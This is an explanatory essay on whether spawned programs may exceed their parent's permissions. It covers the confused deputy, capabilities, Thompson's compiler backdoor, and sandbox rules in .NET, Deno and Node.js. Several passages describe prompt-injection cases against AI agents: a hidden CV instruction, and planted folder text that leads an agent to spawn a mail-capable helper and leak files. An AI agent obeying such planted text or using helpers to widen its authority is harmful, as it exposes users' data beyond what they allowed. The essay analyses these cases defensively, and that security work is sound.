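# Privilege ceilings on spawned subprograms: may a program create helpers with more permissions than it has?

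## What it means for a program to create a more powerful one

Programs routinely create other programs. A shell, the program that reads typed commands, starts a new program for most of them. A compiler turns source text into an executable file. A deployment service launches servers for its customers, and an AI agent (a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task) can start other agents to do part of its work. The program that creates another is the parent and the program it creates is the child, whether the parent starts, writes, compiles or configures it.

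Operating systems and online services limit what each program may do, such as which files it may read or which machines it may contact. A privilege ceiling is a rule that a child program's permissions may not exceed a stated limit, usually its parent's permissions. Without such a rule, a tightly restricted program may be able to create and direct a less restricted helper.

### Permissions and least privilege

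A permission is an operation that the system lets a program perform directly on a resource, such as reading a particular file. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) uses an airline to explain why permissions should differ. A reservation agent may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names the agent can supply. A boarding agent may also print the list of everyone on a flight. The airline might keep that list from reservation agents so that a police request for it must go through the right level of management.

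The same paper contains the standard statement of least privilege, that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason is that a program with few permissions can do little harm when it fails. Saltzer and Schroeder added that privileged programs then interact less, which makes accidental misuse rarer, and that anyone investigating a misused privilege has fewer programs to audit. The US government's catalogue of security controls, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, still applies the principle to users and to the processes that act for them.

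Ordinary computers have often fallen well short of it. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) uses the card game Solitaire as an example. The game needs to draw in its own window, receive clicks and perhaps save to a file that the player picks. On the widely used operating systems of the time, it ran with all its user's permissions, so it could search the user's email and sell the interesting parts without breaking any of the system's rules.

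### Ambient authority, capabilities and confused deputies

Solitaire could reach the email because of ambient authority, which is permission that applies automatically to whatever a program names, without the program specifying which permission to use. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) compares it to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens by itself if the person walking up is worthy. With Unix file permissions, for example, a program passes the system a file name without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails.

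The alternative is a capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and permits its use. A theatre ticket with a seat number is a fair everyday likeness, since it picks out one seat and admits the holder to it. Miller and Shapiro showed the difference with two Unix commands that copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the copying program receives two names, so it must have permission to open any file the user might conceivably name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files first and passes the open connections along. Those two connections are all that the copying program needs. (On a normal Unix system it still runs with the user's full permissions, but it could do the job without them.)

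A confused deputy is a program that a less privileged party leads to misuse permissions it legitimately holds. In Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a compiler with permission to write to a billing file overwrote it because a user had supplied the file's name. Language models make the problem harder to fix. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C described a recruitment system in which a model scores CVs and a candidate hides an instruction in their CV to approve the application. Because such a model has no enforced boundary between instructions and data, David C called it "inherently confusable" and argued that designers can reduce the risk but not remove it.

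### Permission and authority

Authority is everything a program can bring about, directly or by getting other programs to act, though Miller, Yee and Shapiro use the word for access to a resource as such. Alan Karp gave an example of how authority differs from permission in a mailing-list discussion that began with Nicol (2026), in *Permity*. A web server stores its home page in a file that only the server and its administrator may read. Anyone who requests the page sees the contents, because the server reads the file and sends it out, so any secrets stored there would be exposed despite the file's restricted permissions. The visitor has the authority to see what is in the file despite having no permission to read it.

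Karp also concluded that because authority depends on how the other program behaves, a change in the server's behaviour changes the visitor's authority, even if nobody changes a permission. Miller and Shapiro thought it unclear whether least privilege should mean least permission or least authority, and they considered the difference enormous. A program that can create other programs is an example of how large that difference can be.

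### The ceiling, and a folder that leaves by mail

Write P for the set of permissions that a program holds. The usual ceiling is then

P(child) ⊆ P(parent)

which reads: every permission of the child is also a permission of the parent. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for groups of cooperating agents, uses this formula for delegated work and adds similar limits on scope, budget and expiry date. The comparison has to go by meaning. Permission to read customer case 123 falls within permission to read all support records, and the software that enforces the ceiling needs some rule for recognising that.

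Now take a parent whose job is to summarise the documents in a project folder. It can create and instruct a child that may also send mail. Leaving aside the permission to create and instruct, the two sets are

P(parent) = {read the folder}

P(child) = {read the folder, send mail}

The child breaks the ceiling because its permission set includes "send mail" and the parent's does not. Suppose a document in the folder contains planted text that takes over the parent's behaviour. The parent creates the child and tells it to mail the folder's contents to an outside address. The child reads the files and sends the message. It has permission to do both, so every check the system makes gives the correct result. P(parent) is still {read the folder}, but the parent's authority now includes sending the folder's contents to any address.

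The folder can still leak even if the child has no access to it. With P(child) = {send mail}, the parent can read the files itself and put the text into the child's instructions, which the child can then mail out, although neither program could have leaked the folder alone.

This defeats least privilege fairly directly. Someone gave the parent only the one permission that summarising needs, expecting this to limit the damage from a mistake or a hijacking, but it no longer does. An auditor who wants to know the worst the parent can do has to examine every program it can create, and every program those can create in turn. The US catalogue has a control for a closely related problem. Under that control, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-6(8) Privilege Levels For Code Execution*, organisations should prevent software from running at higher privilege than the users who run it, since those users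 could otherwise indirectly gain more privilege than anyone assigned them. Each organisation chooses which software the control covers.

A list of a program's direct permissions can mislead about what the program can bring about. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measured this by listing 599 outcomes a coding agent might cause, such as reading stored credentials or deleting files outside its workspace, and working out which participants in the system could achieve each one. In the agent OpenCode, Build mode is the normal working mode, and Plan mode bars the main agent from ordinary file editing. Both modes reached the same 537 outcomes, each achievable by a single participant. Plan's main agent kept its shell and could also delegate to helpers that edit files. The shell alone would have got round the editing ban, so the result does not isolate the effect of the helpers. Gemini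 CLI's Plan mode, which removes the shell, reached 76 outcomes, compared with 552 in that agent's other modes.

In the mail example, a ceiling would block the helper when the program tries to create it. *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes a similar case. A coordinating agent may read and transform confidential contracts, and may transmit them only to the user or to internal destinations. It may create a formatting agent that can transform the contracts and transmit them only to the user. If it tries to add an outside web address to the formatting agent's destinations, the system rejects the grant before the formatting agent does any work.

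A ceiling compares only permissions, so it misses some kinds of authority. If a mail program is already running and takes requests from the parent, the parent can use it to send the folder out without creating a child. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) also notes that a ceiling limits what a sub-agent can obtain from the access-control system, but not what it can learn from its parent. Permissions can also be too coarse. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, point out that a permission to send mail doesn't specify which mail. A parent that needs this permission for weekly reports can pass it to a child that mails out contracts, and the subset formula still holds. Wei and Xiong also observe that two agents with permission for one purchase each will buy two things, which is why *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* requires the combined budgets of all a parent's children to fit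 within what the parent has left.

### When the child has a fixed task

The mail example assumes a child that does whatever its parent instructs. Miller and Shapiro distinguish two ways of estimating authority that bear on this assumption. The first considers only how permissions are arranged, which in effect treats every program as hostile, so it is safe but often far too pessimistic. The second also considers what some of the programs do, and can give a much tighter limit.

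Suppose the child ignores all input and sends one fixed sentence, "the summary is ready", to the project's owner. It still breaks the ceiling because it has permission to send mail, but the parent gains only the ability to trigger that message. The parent can choose when to start the child, so the owner might learn something from the timing, but the child doesn't send the folder's contents. A child that accepts a report number and mails that report to the owner falls somewhere in between, because the parent can choose which report is sent but not who receives it.

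The tighter limit depends on somebody reading the child's code correctly, and by Karp's argument an update to the child can widen the parent's authority. A fixed task is an even weaker assurance when the child is a language model. Even if the designers gave the parent no way to instruct the child, anyone who can put a document in the folder can do so if the child reads that folder.

### Where the extra permission comes from

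A child program can have permissions of its own because an administrator attached them beforehand to the program or to the account it runs under. They apply no matter who starts the child, and the administrator may never have heard of this parent. The parent only starts the child and, usually, passes it some input.

A service can also create the child on request. For example, a parent might request a new server from a deployment service. The service has broad permissions because it works for many customers, and it might give the server some that the parent never had. The service is a natural place to enforce a ceiling because it receives the request before the child exists. *L3M* (2026) enforces such a ceiling for AI agents. A harness, the software that runs the agents, creates each child at its parent's request and refuses any grant that goes beyond the parent's. It also lends the child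 a computing budget out of the parent's. The obvious check, comparing a grant with the stored grant of the agent at the top of the tree, fails one level down because children receive references belonging to their parent that the stored grant does not list.

Finally, the child can get its permissions from whoever later runs it. If a program with few permissions writes a script and an administrator runs it, then on a system with ambient authority the script can do everything the administrator can. A check at the time of writing could not have compared the script's permissions with the program's, because the script had none until somebody ran it.

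### Why designers allow it

Changing a password is the standard counterexample to imposing a strict ceiling everywhere. Suppose a system keeps every user's password record in one file. Users must be able to change their own records, but permission to edit the file would let them change everyone else's too. The usual solution is a small program that may edit the file, checks who is running it, and changes only that person's record. Unix has a special mechanism for starting such programs. Under a strict ceiling, the program could edit the file only if the user could too, so the system would have to let users edit the whole file, which violates least privilege.

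Amplification is the general term for a controlled step that gives a program permissions its caller lacks. Saltzer and Schroeder described a broader arrangement that depends on it, the protected subsystem, in which only a certain set of programs can access some data directly and other programs must call them through specified entry points. Such a subsystem can enforce rules that plain file permissions cannot express. It might release the average of a set of figures but withhold the figures themselves, or allow a change only if two users agree. In each case the caller gets narrow authority instead of a broad permission. This protection depends on the subsystem's code, and a flaw there can make the subsystem a confused deputy. In the discussion that Nicol started, Mark Miller classed the confused deputy as one of many bugs that give a participant more authority than anyone intended.

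Designers can prevent accidental amplification while keeping the useful kind in two main ways. They can cap every child at its parent's permissions and require a separate grant from an independent authority for anything broader. Or they can show new permissions to a person before they take effect, as in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026), where only a new grant from the user can raise an agent's ceiling, however good the agent's record.

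## The Tymshare compiler that overwrote the billing file

The term "confused deputy" comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Norm Hardy published an account of it in 1988.

Tymshare kept its FORTRAN compiler in a directory called SYSX, and customers ran it by typing `RUN (SYSX)FORT`. They could also name a file to receive optional debugging output. To learn which language features people used, the staff made the compiler record usage in a statistics file, `(SYSX)STAT`, and built that name into the compiler. They gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to files in its own directory.

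SYSX also contained the billing file, `(SYSX)BILL`. A customer who had learned the file's name gave that name to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system in a request to open the file for writing, and the operating system allowed the request because the compiler had a home files licence. The compiler then wrote debugging information over the billing data, which was lost.

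Write U for the customer's permissions and S for permission to write files in SYSX. Starting a program on this system gave it the customer's permissions, which is how the compiler could read the customer's source code. The licence added S, so the running compiler held

P(compiler) = U ∪ S

that is, everything in either set. The customer's session was the parent and the compiler was the child, and the child exceeded its parent by the whole of S. The extra permission came from staff who had attached it to the compiler beforehand, for a purpose that had nothing to do with debugging output.

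Hardy called this a "nearly true story" with inessential details changed, and other versions differ. Hardy placed it about eleven years before publication, so around 1977. An anonymous online summary, Agent Communications Vault's *The Confused Deputy (or why capabilities might have been invented)*, gives roughly 1974, but Hardy's date is better evidence. Frantz (2015), in *Do capabilities work?*, places the incident on the SDS 940, a timesharing computer that Hardy doesn't name, and says the licence covered reading as well as writing. In Miller and colleagues' version, which they acknowledge is simplified, the compiler writes the bills itself. In MIT's lecture notes, *Capabilities and other protection mechanisms*, the customer names STAT instead of BILL, a change that matters when choosing a remedy.

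### The fixes that Hardy rejected

The obvious response is to make the compiler check the file name it receives. Hardy went through several such checks:

- **Refuse any file outside the customer's own directory.** Customers had good reasons to send output to other directories.
- **Refuse any file in SYSX.** The programmers wrote the output code before the name SYSX existed. Someone with legitimate access to that directory might also want output there.
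- **Refuse BILL by name.** SYSX held other sensitive files, so the staff would have to update the compiler whenever they added one.

Hardy did not blame the code that wrote the debugging output, which was correct until the staff added the licence. To notice the problem, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, and even then it wasn't clear what to change.

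A more careful check would test whether the customer has permission to write the named file. The MIT notes explain that this is hard to do from inside a Unix program, because the program has to repeat the system's own permission rules for the file and for every directory on the way to it. An attacker may also replace the file after the check but before the program opens it, for example with a link to a protected file. Alan Karp also objected, in a discussion that began with Miller (2026), *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, that in many settings letting the deputy know a requester's permissions can break company policy or even the law. This hardly matters for a compiler, but it counts against the check as a general remedy.

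Tymshare could also change the operating system's rule for opening files, and had evidently been doing so for some time. Hardy found that each clause allowing a new kind of access made some secure programs insecure, and each new restriction broke working programs. The last time Hardy wrote the rule down, it needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

### Switching hats

Tymshare added a system call, a request that programs can make to the operating system, that let a program "switch hats" by choosing which of its two authorities to use. The compiler could select the customer's authority before opening the debugging file. It would then be asking, in Hardy's words, "by the authority vested in me by my invoker", and a request to open BILL would fail. Afterwards, it could select its home files licence to write STAT.

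This handles the incident correctly and also protects STAT, because a customer who names STAT for debugging output has no permission to write to it. But the programmers must choose the right authority at each point where the compiler opens a file.

Some of Tymshare's applications soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy doesn't describe them, but suppose the compiler also read a commercial library that a third company had licensed to certain customers. It would then need the customer's authority for source code, its own for statistics and the library owner's for the library. A call that chooses only between "mine" and "my invoker's" could not select the third. Tymshare also had forms of authority that did not concern files. Hardy reported that there was no obvious way to extend the idea to them, and that the changes spread through the system.

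### One program with two sources of authority

Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources and no way to keep them separate. Its programmers intended it to use the licence for statistics and the customer's permissions for debugging output, but the system gave them no way to specify this. When the compiler tried to open a file, the system accepted any permission that allowed it, so the licence let the compiler open BILL.

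In the discussion Miller started, Karp defines a confused deputy more briefly as one that "uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else". The customer designated the file BILL, and the compiler's permission to write to it came from Tymshare. The compiler got the name and the permission separately because a file name carries no permission.

A capability both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. In Hardy's solution, Tymshare would install the compiler with a capability to STAT, which the compiler would use to record statistics without needing to know the file's name. The customer would supply a capability to the file that should receive debugging output, and the compiler would use that capability to write the output.

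A customer who wanted to overwrite BILL would then have to supply a capability to it, which the customer doesn't have. Typing the name wouldn't work, because the compiler wouldn't open files by name. For the same reason, a customer couldn't send debugging output to STAT. The compiler could still write statistics there, but only with the capability Tymshare had given it for that purpose.

The open file connections that a Unix shell passes to `cat` come close to this. In University of Texas lecture slides on Hardy's case, a small launcher program opens the debugging file and hands the open connection to the compiler. The launcher itself needs only limited permissions. Matt Rice noted in the Miller discussion that this method is awkward for compilers because source files often refer to other files by name. He suggested that a compiler could instead receive a dictionary that pairs each file name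 with its contents.

Hardy reported that capability systems were smaller than comparable systems based on access lists and performed excellently. Hardy gave no measurements, and Key Logic, the company on the article's byline, had its own capability system, KeyKOS. Hardy also warned that adding capabilities to a traditional system sometimes combined the disadvantages of both, which is a reason for some caution about the Unix version.

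A programmer can still misuse capabilities. Miller and colleagues compare them to keys on a ring. A deputy that tries every key until one opens the door can be confused even though each key is distinct. The deputy has to keep track of what each key is for, which is easier when a key arrives with the request it belongs to.

There is also a limit that careful programming with capabilities does not remove. In 2016, Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, gave what they believed was the first formal definition of a program free from these attacks. For each protected location, one of two things must be true:

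1. The attacker's actions make no difference to its final contents.
2. The attacker could have written those contents directly.

A model of the compiler showed that ordinary access control allows the attack on the billing file, while capabilities stop it. But capabilities did not stop an attacker from influencing the values that a deputy, such as the compiler, writes to a file it is meant to write. At Tymshare, a customer could have skewed the compiler's statistics by compiling thousands of strange programs.

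Rajani and colleagues proved that capabilities prevent every attack under their definition if privileged code starts without access to write capabilities for the protected locations. A compiler that records statistics can't meet that condition. Their definition therefore lets designers mark certain steps as intended exceptions, such as calculating a bill from the customer's source code. This seems the right way to treat STAT too, since the file exists to record what customers do.

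### What a ceiling would have done

Suppose Tymshare had capped the compiler at its customer's permissions, so that it held U instead of U ∪ S. The customer had no permission to write to BILL or STAT, so the compiler could not have overwritten the billing file, but it also could not have recorded statistics. Letting every customer write to STAT would be as unsafe as letting every user edit the password file.

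If Tymshare exempts the compiler from the ceiling, the statistics work again and so does the attack. A compromise is to narrow the licence from the whole of SYSX to STAT alone:

P(compiler) = U ∪ {write STAT}

Least privilege recommends this because the compiler never needed to write to BILL, and it would have saved the billing data. But a customer could still destroy the statistics by naming STAT as the debugging file, which is the attack in the MIT notes. Hardy anticipated this attack and reminded anyone attempting a solution without capabilities that STAT needs protection too.

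| Arrangement | Compiler can record statistics | BILL is safe | STAT is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for all of SYSX | Yes | No | No |
| Licence for STAT only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ceiling at the customer's permissions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Switching hats, used correctly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Capabilities, used correctly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Here "safe" means that a customer can't overwrite the billing file by naming it as the debugging output. All five arrangements let the compiler write ordinary debugging files for the customer.

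The narrower licence would have prevented Tymshare's loss, so Karp's view that least privilege has nothing to do with the confused deputy is too strong as advice about damage. Karp is right about the cause, though, because even with the narrower licence the compiler would still have permissions from two sources and no way to specify which one it was using.

The capability version of the compiler breaks a strict ceiling because it can write STAT and the customer can't, but the customer cannot trick it into overwriting either file. A program can also respect the ceiling and still be tricked. In another example from the MIT notes, Alice emails someone a file from a project directory she shares with Bob. Bob can replace that file with a link to one of Alice's private files. Her mail program, which runs with her permissions and no others, then opens the private file and sends it out.

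A ceiling stops a parent from gaining permissions by confusing its own child, because the child has none that the parent lacks. It doesn't protect against a third party who can influence what the child does. To prevent that, the child or the system has to connect each permission with the request that justifies its use.

Some recent work tries to do this by attaching the ceiling to each request instead of each program. In the scheme of Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, a request starts with a set of permissions C₀, and each later step may keep or reduce that set but never enlarge it:

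Cₙ ⊆ … ⊆ C₁ ⊆ C₀

C₀ covers both what the requester may do directly and what the requester may cause. A bank customer can therefore have a payment gateway move money without direct access to the banking system. A Tymshare customer's request would not include writing to BILL, so the compiler could not write to it as part of that request. Gallo treats the write to STAT as the compiler's own housekeeping, which starts separately and isn't limited by C₀.

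That division is hard to enforce. The compiler writes to STAT only because a customer has run it, so the request causes the write in the ordinary sense. Gallo's distinction depends on whether the request specified the target and whether the requester was entitled to cause the action. Gallo acknowledges that a manipulated program might present an action caused by a request as its own, and leaves preventing this to future work. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) adds that restricting who may start such independent actions isn't enough, since a request can still trigger one.

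A later paper, *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (Gallo, 2026), considers steps with more than one cause. By default, such a step gets only the permissions that all its causes share. If we treat a statistics record as the joint result of the customer's request and the compiler's licence, the permissions available are U ∩ S, which is empty for an ordinary customer, so writing the record would require an explicit, authorised exception. Someone still has to specify which authority applies to which write, as the compiler's programmers did with the switch-hats call.

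### Could Tymshare have used a simpler design?

A contributor to Wikipedia's *Talk:Confused deputy problem* called the compiler example "trivial to solve". The compiler could run as a service that returns its output to the customer's program, which could save it wherever the customer has permission to write. The service would never open an output file that a customer chose.

This would have prevented the loss of the billing data. Another contributor replied that customers may not want to keep a program waiting for the result, which is an inconvenience rather than a security flaw. A more serious difficulty is that the service also has to read source files. If Frantz is right that the licence covered reading, a customer could have named BILL as the source file and perhaps seen billing records quoted in the error messages. The customer's program would therefore also have to send the text of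 the source file and of any other files it refers to.

The same discussion includes a suggestion that the compiler refuse to overwrite existing files. This would protect BILL and STAT, but customers could no longer replace yesterday's debugging output with today's, and they could still create new files in SYSX.

A better proposal is to have a separate small program write the statistics. The compiler would run with only the customer's permissions, and the helper would have permission only to write STAT. The MIT notes describe this design for Unix and call it "not so convenient", because the compiler can't simply open the file and write to it. Tymshare would also need to control who may run the helper, or customers could send it false statistics directly. In the notes' solution, the compiler belongs to a special group whose only privilege is to run the helper. In a variation, the helper opens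 the statistics file and passes the open connection back to the compiler.

In either version, the compiler is still allowed to run the helper, and its customer is not. This is a small, deliberate exception to the ceiling, and it is much easier to inspect than permission to write anywhere in SYSX.

So the sceptics are right that a competent designer could have prevented this loss without rebuilding the operating system around capabilities. But their designs work for much the same reason as Hardy's. They use the customer's permissions for the customer's files and never apply the permission to write STAT to a file name that a customer supplies. The contributor who called the example trivial also suspected that the real problem is recognising when a service can be tricked. Hardy made the same complaint about code that had been correct until somebody added a licence.

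One incident isn't enough to show which kind of system is better overall. In a 2015 exchange about the paper by Miller and colleagues, Jerry Leichter objected that it picks examples that favour capabilities, and argued that some can be reversed to favour access lists. In the compiler's case the uncertainty is about which object a permission is meant for, while in Leichter's reversed example it is about which people belong to a group. Bill Frantz replied that capabilities support many policies that access lists don't, including least privilege.

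## Compilers and code generators: whose permissions the output gets

The Tymshare compiler did its damage while it was running, by writing to the wrong file. A compiler also produces a program, which may run with much broader permissions than the compiler had, perhaps months later and for a different person. The compiler needs permission only to read the source text and write the output file, even if the program it produces deletes files.

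Other code generators raise the same problem, including libraries that build small programs while an application runs and language models that write scripts. There are three main answers to the question of whose permissions the output should get:

- **The runner's permissions.** The program can do whatever the person or program executing it can do. Ordinary operating systems treat most programs this way.
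- **The generator's permissions.** The program can do no more than the code that generated it, whoever runs it later.
- **Granted permissions.** A person decides what this particular program may do.

A generator's permissions are the privilege ceiling for the programs it produces. When a compiler works for a customer, however, the sensible ceiling is the customer's permissions, because the customer's source text determines what the program will do. The compiler's own permission to record statistics, for example, shouldn't pass to every program it compiles.

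### Thompson's altered compiler

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes an attack that succeeds because a program gets the permissions of whoever runs it. The attack targets the Unix `login` command, which checks a user's password and must be able to start a session for anyone.

Thompson altered the C compiler to recognise the source code of `login` and compile it into a command that accepted a second password, known to Thompson, as well as the correct one. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so Thompson added another alteration that made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both alterations into the new compiler. Thompson could then compile the altered source once, install the result as the official compiler and restore the clean source. Every later compiler built with that compiler would carry both alterations, and no source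 file would show them.

Thompson used a harmless example to explain how a compiler can retain something that its source no longer contains. Suppose programmers want the compiler to recognise `\v` as the vertical tab, character code 11. They write 11 in the compiler's source, compile it and install the new compiler. They can then replace the 11 in the source with `\v`, because the installed compiler already translates `\v` to 11.

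The compiler needs none of `login`'s permissions to do this. It writes an ordinary output file, and the system supplies the permissions when it runs `login`. But the attacker needs permission to replace the official compiler once, so the lecture doesn't show that anyone who can run a compiler can take over the machine.

The other two answers don't protect `login`. A version capped at the compiler's permissions could not log anyone in. A person asked to approve the command's permissions would see the usual list, since the altered version needs nothing extra. Reading the source would not reveal the alteration either. Thompson concluded that people can't trust code they did not entirely create themselves. A ceiling is more useful for generated programs that have no reason to hold more permissions than their generator, such as a plug-in or a script for a single task.

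### A compiler that knows its client's permits

*module permissions* (2013), one designer's personal notes for a programming language, includes a privilege ceiling for compilers. The design is a sketch with no implementation.

In this design, a module (a separately written part of a program) needs a permit for each sensitive resource, such as the user's contact list. The designer wanted permits to make sense to casual users, for example by identifying which files would leak information and which would change. Permits also had to cover indirect access. A module without a permit for the contact list either can't use a module that has one, or can use it only if that module observes the same restriction while working for it.

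The designer then applied this to compilation. The system might forbid a module to write executable files directly but still let it use the compiler, which would check the code first. The compiler would know which permits its client, the module requesting compilation, already had. Write A for the permits that a submitted subprogram asks for and C for the client's permits. The compiler accepts the subprogram only if

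A ⊆ C

Otherwise it refuses, because the client would be escalating its own privileges by modifying itself. In an addition dated 8 December, the designer suggested that if the refusal stops the client, the run-time system could ask the account owner whether to grant the new permissions. The generator's permissions are therefore the normal limit, though the account owner could make an exception.

This would have two advantages over inspecting the finished program. The comparison happens before the subprogram can run, and the owner sees a request for particular permissions instead of pages of source code. The exception still depends on how well the owner judges such requests.

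Making A complete is the difficult part. Under the notes, the compiler works out the permits when the programmer hasn't listed them, but it can't generally predict which file a program will open if the file name arrives only at run time. It would have to assume the program could open any file, or add a check to the output. The ban on writing executables directly is also hard to enforce, since a module with permission to write text can write a script or settings file that another program later acts on.

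### .NET and the recorded call stack

Microsoft's .NET Framework had rules for code generated at run time. It could run code from several sources in one process, with different permissions for each source. Each assembly, the unit in which .NET packages compiled code, had a set of permissions called its grant set. Assemblies from the internet could be partly trusted, with a small grant set, while Microsoft's own libraries were fully trusted. Microsoft's *Security and On-the-Fly Code Generation* describes the basic danger as generating code for a less trusted caller and then running it with more trust.

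.NET originally required a special permission to emit code, meaning to build new code in memory while a program runs. The standard permission set for internet programs did not include it. A library that emitted code for such a program therefore had to assert the permission, that is, use its own permission on the program's behalf. A mistake in the library could create a security hole. Microsoft removed the requirement in version 2.0 Service Pack 1. Its *Security Issues in Reflection Emit* explains that "generating code is not inherently a privileged operation". The emitted code would have no more permissions than the assembly that emitted it.

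The main mechanism was the anonymously hosted dynamic method, a procedure that a program builds at run time without attaching it to any existing assembly. .NET places the procedure in an assembly of its own, which is fully trusted. That would be dangerous if the procedure took its permissions from its new home or from whoever ran it, so .NET handles it as follows:

1. A partly trusted program emits the procedure, which requires no special permission.
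2. .NET records the call stack, the chain of procedures that led to this point.
3. Whenever something runs the new procedure, .NET checks the recorded information about the program that emitted it.

Suppose an internet program emits a procedure that opens a private file, then gets a fully trusted library to run it. If the procedure ran with the library's permissions, the file would open. In .NET the attempt causes a security error, because the internet program had no permission to open files. Recording the whole chain also restricts code that a trusted library emits on behalf of an internet program, because both are in the chain and the program's weaker permissions still apply.

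Microsoft's *Walkthrough* has a worked example involving private members, the parts of a class that other code normally can't use. A host application can let emitted code ignore this restriction, but only for assemblies whose permissions fall within those of the emitter:

P(target assembly) ⊆ P(emitting call stack)

The example runs the same partly trusted class, `Worker`, in two sandboxes. The second adds the permission for this restricted access.

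| Sandbox | What the emitted code tries to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet permissions | Print a line of text | Works |
| Internet permissions | Call a private procedure of `Worker` in the normal way | Fails |
| Internet permissions | Make the same call, ignoring the privacy restriction | Fails |
| With restricted access added | Make the same call, ignoring the privacy restriction | Works |
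| With restricted access added | Read a non-public property of .NET's own `String` class | Fails |

The last attempt fails because `String` belongs to a fully trusted assembly, while `Worker` has only internet permissions. Microsoft applied much the same rule to procedures attached to existing assemblies. Microsoft's *using lightweight codegen from partial trust* explains that a program could attach them only to assemblies no more trusted than itself.

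The privilege ceiling sometimes failed. *Expressing Yourself* (2013) describes a sandbox escape that combined code compiled at run time with a callback that ran with higher permissions.

### What happened to .NET's permissions and Java's Security Manager

Microsoft removed .NET's machine-wide security policy in .NET Framework 4 and adopted a simpler default division between trusted and restricted code. Its later cross-platform .NET does not support running partly trusted code within a process.

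Java has also abandoned its Security Manager, which dates from Java 1.0 and could restrict what code inside a Java program did. *JEP 411* (Mullan, 2021) announced its deprecation in Java 17, and JDK 24 permanently disabled it in 2025. Applications can no longer turn it on from the command line or while running, according to OpenJDK's *Implement JEP 486*. Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled* says a future release will also remove the programming interface.

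Mullan and Buckley's *JEP 486* explains that the Security Manager had not been the main protection for client-side Java code for many years, that few people used it on servers, and that it took a lot of work to maintain. These reasons have little to do with whether a ceiling is the right rule, but they are some evidence against enforcing different permissions for different pieces of code inside one large process. Every library procedure that touches a sensitive resource has to make the right check, and the maintainers have to keep all those checks correct even if hardly anyone uses them.

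### Workers and subprocesses in Deno and Node.js

Deno, which runs JavaScript and TypeScript programs, applies one set of permissions to all the code on a thread (a single line of execution within a process). A program starts without access to files, the network or other programs, and the user grants access through command-line options or by answering a prompt. For example, `--allow-read=./data` lets the program read from the `./data` directory.

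A new program's permissions depend on how its parent creates it. JavaScript's `eval` runs text as code with the same permissions as its caller. A worker, which runs code on a separate thread, inherits its parent's permissions by default. The parent can reduce them but can't extend them beyond its own, according to Deno's *Workers*. Deno still marks the options for creating workers as unstable.

By default, a Deno program can't start a subprocess, which is a separate program that the operating system runs. If the user allows it with `--allow-run`, the subprocess runs independently of the parent's permissions, which Deno's *Permissions* says "essentially invalidates" the sandbox. For example, a script with permission to start Deno itself can launch a second copy with `--allow-all`, and that copy can do anything its user can.

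Limiting `--allow-run` to one harmless program helps only if the parent can't change that program. Deno's *Security and permissions* warns about a parent that is allowed to run a program and write to the directory containing it. Each permission looks reasonable separately, but together they let the parent overwrite the program with code of its choice and run it outside the sandbox.

Node.js, a system for running JavaScript, has an optional permission model. When a user turns it on, a program can't start child processes or workers without specific permission. In version 22.14, Node.js did not apply the parent's restrictions to child Node.js processes. According to Node.js's *Command-line API*, versions 22.18.0 and 24.4.0 began passing the parent's permission options to these children, in some cases through the environment variable `NODE_OPTIONS`. That variable doesn't restrict programs that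 don't read it, such as a Python interpreter.

| How the parent creates the child | What the child may do |
|---|---|
| Deno `eval` | The same as the calling code |
| Deno worker | The same as the parent, or less |
| Deno subprocess | Whatever the operating system allows, regardless of the parent's permissions |
| Node.js child process running Node.js | Receives the parent's permission options in recent versions |
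| Node.js worker | Receives the parent's permission options unless the parent supplies a different list |

The exception for Node.js workers is deliberate. If a parent supplies its own list of options, even an empty one, that list replaces the inherited options, including the one that turns on the permission model. Node.js' *Permissions* calls the model a "seat belt" for trusted code that might make mistakes, and warns that malicious code can bypass it. The exception would be strange in a model meant to contain hostile programs. Deno aims for stronger protection, though it also advises people running untrusted code to add operating-system sandboxing or a virtual machine.

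### Running code with only the objects it receives

Another way to run generated code is to give it only the permissions attached to the objects it receives. *Access Control* (Laurie, 2009) describes this as the approach of programming languages that use capabilities. Code in such a language can't look inside an object to extract a capability, and it has no global variables through which to reach anything else. It can only use capabilities it has received or build new ones from them.

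Suppose a program asks a language model for code that counts the words in a report, and gives that code only a function that reads the report. The code can count the words, but any attempt to delete the report fails because the code has no function that can delete anything. If the program ran the same code with Deno's `eval`, the code could delete the report if the program had permission to do so.

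Laurie's main example was a gadget, a small JavaScript program from one website that runs inside a page from another. An email page might include a gadget whose author the user knows nothing about. Both programs run as the same user, so the operating system's permissions can't separate them. Google's Caja project let the page give the gadget only selected JavaScript objects. The page could let the gadget draw in one area, receive clicks there and contact the gadget's own website, without giving it the user's email.

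This gives a ceiling without a separate comparison of permission sets. The parent can give the child only what comes from its own capabilities, and Laurie pointed out that a capability derived from others can do no more than they can. For example, a program with permission to write a file could make a capability that writes only well-formed HTML to that file. Another program can later give the child a broader capability, but the child first needs a way to communicate with that program.

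### Checking programs that language models write

In 2026, researchers at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, described two systems that apply this approach to code from language models. In both, the model writes in Scala 3, a programming language whose compiler can track which capabilities each piece of code retains.

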